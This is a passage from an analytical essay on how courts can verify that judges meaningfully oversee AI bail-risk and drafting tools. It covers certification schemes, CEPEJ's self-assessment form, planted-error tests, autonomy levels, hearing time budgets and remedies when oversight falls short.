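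These indicators measure usability. A judge who can navigate the tool and reach the helpline quickly would satisfy all of them, even while signing whatever the tool recommends. Usability still matters for control, because a judge who cannot find the screen that lists the missed court dates cannot check them. The tests with average users could have measured control if participants had had to find a mistake in the output, but Quiniou describes them as tests of the support systems.

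Other parts of the study are more demanding. To find out whether a search engine profiles judges, a certifier would run searches from different user accounts and compare the results. Quiniou also proposes certifying judges, which would include training them to treat an AI tool's proposals critically when drafting a decision. That comes much closer to control, but the summary table does not list it among the certification criteria.

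Defendants would have to click on a banner that tells them about the use of AI and lets them refuse it. The certifier would also check that a refusal sends the case to an ordinary court. But this opt-out does not affect how carefully the judge treats the AI's output in the remaining cases. A defendant in custody may also be afraid to refuse if the ordinary route takes longer.

If a tool recommends detention and the judge cannot explain why, or finds only an irrational or insufficient reason, Quiniou warns against looking for a different justification for the same result. This is the study's most useful idea for judges, and it is stricter than *Loomis*, where independent reasons were enough. But an inspector could enforce it only by knowing what the judge thought before seeing the recommendation.

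In December 2021, while the EU was preparing compulsory rules for high-risk AI, CEPEJ (2021) recommended a practical assessment tool instead of going ahead with a separate certificate. It also recommended training, a pilot project, an expert advisory board and a public register of AI applications. The tool followed in December 2023. The current version, CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), is a form with 29 questions.

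The biggest change is that self-assessment has replaced the outside certifier, although Quiniou had considered self-assessment insufficient on its own for AI in courts. Managers who buy software for courts or supervise its development fill in the form, and they can ask the vendor to complete it as part of a bid.

The five questions on user control still mostly concern information and training. CEPEJ asks whether users know that they are using AI, whether the system is likely to give wrong or misleading results, and whether documentation and training exist. The question about wrong results is an improvement, but a court can answer the follow-up by saying it will give users recommendations. CEPEJ has dropped the tests with average users, keeping only a "handling test" as one possible kind of documentation. In two questions outside this group, it asks whether people have a human alternative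 and whether a system used in decisions about liberty encourages release.

Some bad answers on the form, such as an unclear purpose or insecure data, trigger a warning that managers should reconsider deploying the system, but no answer to the five questions on user control does. If documentation is missing, CEPEJ only advises the court to provide it. A court could buy a bail tool, schedule a hearing every eight minutes and complete the form without stating how much time its judges have. In CEPEJ's defence, the form is mainly for use before a purchase, when managers may not know the timetable yet.

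### Testing whether judges notice errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists like CEPEJ's with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has attended training. This is cheap, but oversight that passes may still fail in practice. In an empirical test, people oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice errors and correct them. Such tests need specialists, and the results may not apply to another court. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing overseers if a checklist leaves doubts.

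A bail court could give each judge 20 closed cases in which researchers have planted a mistake, such as a hospital stay that the tool counted as a missed court date. Researchers would mix in cases without mistakes, so that a judge who rejected everything would not do well. They should never plant mistakes in live cases. If a judge catches 16 of the 20 mistakes, the best estimate of the judge's detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That range is far too wide to decide whether one judge is fit to use the tool. If ten judges together catch 160 of 200, the range for the group narrows to about 74% to 85%, which is narrow enough to decide whether the court should use the tool.

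The same method could help set the minimum. Suppose judges catch half of the planted mistakes with three minutes per file, 80% with five minutes and 82% with eight. Five minutes would be sensible, because three more minutes would achieve very little. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so a legislature or a judicial council would have to decide whether 80% is enough. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. Courts can define steps and measure how well they work against known kinds of error, but someone still has to choose what counts as "sufficient" and defend that choice.

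Planted errors also have limits as a test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that they measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that were planted. A judge who spots every hospital stay may miss a file that mixes up two men with the same name. Using mistakes from past appeals would broaden the test. Courts would also need to repeat it, since judges may become worse at checking after years of relying on a tool, even if their number and hours stay the same.

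A bad result does not show what went wrong. Gaube and colleagues separate conditions that a court could examine in turn: whether the information was available, and whether people noticed it, interpreted it correctly and were able to act on it. If the screen hides the reasons for an absence, the court should change the screen. If judges notice the hospital stay but detain the man anyway because they fear blame, a better screen will not help.

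### Grading by autonomy and by stakes

Amoroso and Tamburrini base their approach to courts on the examples of weapons and surgical robots. For weapons, they favour a strict default in which a person selects the target or chooses among targets that a program suggests. Lower levels of human control would need an internationally agreed exception, such as one for systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

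The surgical robots show why a level of autonomy is not enough to set a minimum. ROBODOC mills bone according to a plan, and the experimental STAR robot has stitched pig intestines. Both can carry out a task while a surgeon supervises, so they can operate at the same level. But soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so STAR probably needs closer attention. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "bridge rules" that take account of the task, the setting and the way the system works. In courts, the setting is the area of law. Each rule would assign one of four levels:

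| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person does the work with a program's support | Generally, with training and transparency |
| L1 | A program proposes and a person decides, but must justify any departure | Routine activities, and at most this level for liberty or family life |
| L2 | A program issues a binding decision, which a person reviews only if a party asks | Routine activities |
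| L3 | A program issues a binding and final decision | Only for rights that people can give up, with everyone's informed consent |

The rule on departures makes L1 a poor choice for bail. Like the extra report that Spanish police officers must write when they disagree with VioGén, it gives a busy judge a reason to agree with the tool. Amoroso and Tamburrini also give the admissibility of evidence as an example of a routine activity. It may be routine in many civil cases, but excluding a confession can decide a criminal trial. Even L0 does not specify how carefully the judge must work.

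*Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis on the EU and the United Kingdom, ties the level of human involvement to the value and complexity of a civil case. In small, simple disputes, AI could draft the whole judgment while a judge supervises and corrects it. The judge would first have to tell both parties, and either could block the use of AI by objecting. The parties would also receive a report showing the judge's changes. Deputat does not set an exact limit for these disputes but discusses existing procedures for claims of up to €5,000 in the EU and £5,000 in Scotland.

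The value of a claim is easy to establish but a crude measure of what is at stake. A €900 deposit can matter more to a tenant than €50,000 to an insurer. The right to object partly makes up for this, because the tenant can insist on a judge who writes the decision. The report of changes is less helpful, because a judge who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never reads it. A judge who wants to look diligent can also make trivial edits.

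Loss of liberty is a better criterion for criminal cases and just as easy to apply. It is still coarse, since it treats a night in a cell the same as six months in jail, and it leaves out serious losses such as a home or the custody of a child. A court could use both the level of autonomy, to limit what the tool may do, and the stakes, to determine how much work a person has to put in.

### Forty bail cases in a day

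Such a minimum could leave too little time for the hearing itself. For example, a hypothetical court hears 40 bail cases in 360 minutes, or 9 minutes each. A new rule gives the judge at least 5 minutes to read the file and form a view before seeing the risk score, and 3 minutes to check the information behind the score. That leaves at most one minute for the lawyers and the defendant.

| Arrangement | Cases per day | Judge's own assessment | Judge's check of the inputs | Left for the parties |
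|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum added to the present list | 40 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Hearings of 12 minutes | 30 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| A clerk checks the inputs beforehand | 40 | 5 minutes | None | 4 minutes |
| No risk score | 40 | 5 minutes | None | 4 minutes |

With 12 minutes per case, the parties get a reasonable amount of time, but the court can hear only 30 of the 40 cases each day. The other ten people have to wait, probably in jail, so a rule meant to prevent wrongful detention would prolong detention for some of them. Hearing all 40 cases would take 480 minutes a day, a third more than the court has.

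If a clerk checks the inputs, the work takes two hours of the clerk's day and the list stays at 40. The judge would depend on the clerk's work but would still know whether anyone had compared the score with the file. This seems the best option for a court that wants to keep the tool.

The last row is awkward for supporters of the tool because, without the score, the parties also get four minutes and the court needs no extra judges or clerks. The score is worth using only if it improves decisions more than spending the same time on something else would. In the Dane County trial, judges who had a score made mistakes about as often as those who did not.

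A court could also save time by checking the inputs only when the judge is inclined to detain. If that happened in 16 of the 40 cases, the checks would take 48 minutes instead of 120, and the parties would get 2.8 minutes on average. But nobody would check a score that was wrongly low.

### Box-ticking

A minimum measured in minutes is easy to evade. A judge can open a file, answer emails for five minutes and then look at the score. A better rule would require a recorded result. For example, the rule could require the judge to enter "release" or "detain" with a short reason before the score appears, and require whoever checks the inputs to note which document confirms each one.

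Judges in a hurry may still write "flight risk" 40 times a day. An experienced colleague could check a small random sample of entries against the case files, which would make empty entries riskier for judges without adding much work. The entries would also show how often judges agree with the tool before seeing its answer, the figure missing from the Catalan debate about overrides.

Courts can also treat oversight as a formality. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. The simplest remedy is for the court to publish its minimum figure before the tool goes into use, so that it has to explain any shortfall.

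### Who verifies, and the cost to judicial independence

Quiniou considered assessment by the vendor, by CEPEJ or a linked institute, by approved private bodies and by monitoring software, and saw advantages in combining approaches. A possible model was the Council of Europe's directorate for the quality of medicines, which has about 400 employees. Few courts could afford anything similar for their own tools.

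A mixture of overseers makes sense because nobody has access to all the evidence. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases and people who enforce the rules. In a court, these could be the judge, a technical unit and an outside inspector. Someone also has to write down who does what. When Gaube and colleagues tested their documentation template on a hiring system, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of its two overseers was responsible for what.

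Checking the judges themselves is more delicate. To verify that a judge has read a file before seeing the score, someone has to record when the judge opened the file and what the judge entered. A ministry with this data could rank judges by speed or by how often they depart from the tool, and use the ranking in promotion decisions. Quiniou's indicators include a safeguard against profiling judges, but a log of how judges exercise control over AI would make profiling easier.

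Some precautions would reduce this risk. The judges' council, rather than the ministry, could keep the logs and publish figures only for whole courts. It could open an individual judge's log only for an appeal or for disciplinary proceedings that have already begun. On appeal, the parties would normally need to know only that the judge had entered a view before the score appeared, not what that view was. Keeping the view private would protect the judge's deliberations and make judges more likely to write honestly.

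However, figures for whole courts can hide an individual judge who never reads anything. Random checks by colleagues might find that judge, but only if the reviewers can report what they see. No arrangement can completely protect judges from pressure and catch every judge who neglects the work, so a court that puts independence first will have to accept that some rubber-stamping goes undetected.

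### Tools that change after approval

For systems that keep learning, Quiniou thought a certifier could permanently approve only stable features, such as the data sources. The rest would need continuous monitoring by an AI officer or separate software. But monitoring software can also fail, and a tool might then still look certified after it had stopped meeting the standard. That would cast doubt on the decisions judges had made with it.

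CEPEJ allows courts to use its form again when a tool is updated, but the form would not show whether the update had changed the scores. A court could find out by running a fixed set of, say, 500 closed cases through each new version. If no score crosses a cut-off and the vendor has not changed the inputs, the approval could stand. If 15 scores cross a cut-off, someone should examine those cases before judges start using the update.

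An update can also weaken human control without making the tool worse. Judges who have learned to spot the old version's mistakes may overlook the new version's, even if there are fewer of them. If the kinds of mistakes change, the court should repeat the test with its judges. Updates to drafting tools take more work to check, because a technician cannot compare two drafts as easily as two scores, so someone has to read a sample.

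All of this depends on the vendor announcing updates and keeping the old version available in the meantime. Bauer argues that until the AI Act's duties begin in late 2027, only contracts might determine whether an AI system has real human backup. A court buying a tool now should put these conditions in its contract.

### What happens below the minimum

A ban suits cases where the problem is the tool or the court's schedule. If judges cannot check a score, or never have time to, the court should stop using it for that task. In Quiniou's plan, an inspection section could suspend or withdraw a certificate. A ban can prevent harm before it happens, but the court needs staff who can still do the work without the tool, such as stenographers if it bans automated transcription.

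Annulment suits a failure in a single case. A new bail hearing takes 12 minutes, so the defendant should get one automatically if the record shows that nobody checked the inputs. Repeating a two-week civil trial for the same reason would be excessive, so the losing party should have to show that the missing check could have affected the result.

Deputat worries that losing parties would abuse such appeals, and proposes that the use of AI should not be a ground of appeal in small cases. This rule is fair if the complaint is only that the court used AI, since the parties could have objected earlier. But it should not cover a complaint that the judge never reviewed the draft. Deputat also wants to prohibit rubber-stamping, and the losing party is often the only person with a reason to report it.

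The third possibility is that responsibility moves to the deployer. Wagner argues that below a certain standard, an organisation should no longer be able to claim that its system is under human control just because a person is present. The rules for fully automated decisions should then apply. If a court required 12 minutes per case but scheduled eight, its administration would have to answer for the decisions as if no judge had taken part, which would give it a good reason to schedule the full 12 minutes.

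It also gives judges a reason to stay below the minimum, because they would escape blame. Wagner points to a useful precedent in aviation, a 2014 EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations can still be punished. A court could similarly protect judges who report that they lacked the time for a check, and discipline those who had the time and skipped it.

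Reporting would have to be easy, perhaps a single click when the list overruns, and the reports would have to go to someone with the power to shorten the list. A court president who receives 30 reports in a month and leaves the list unchanged can hardly claim that the judges were in control.
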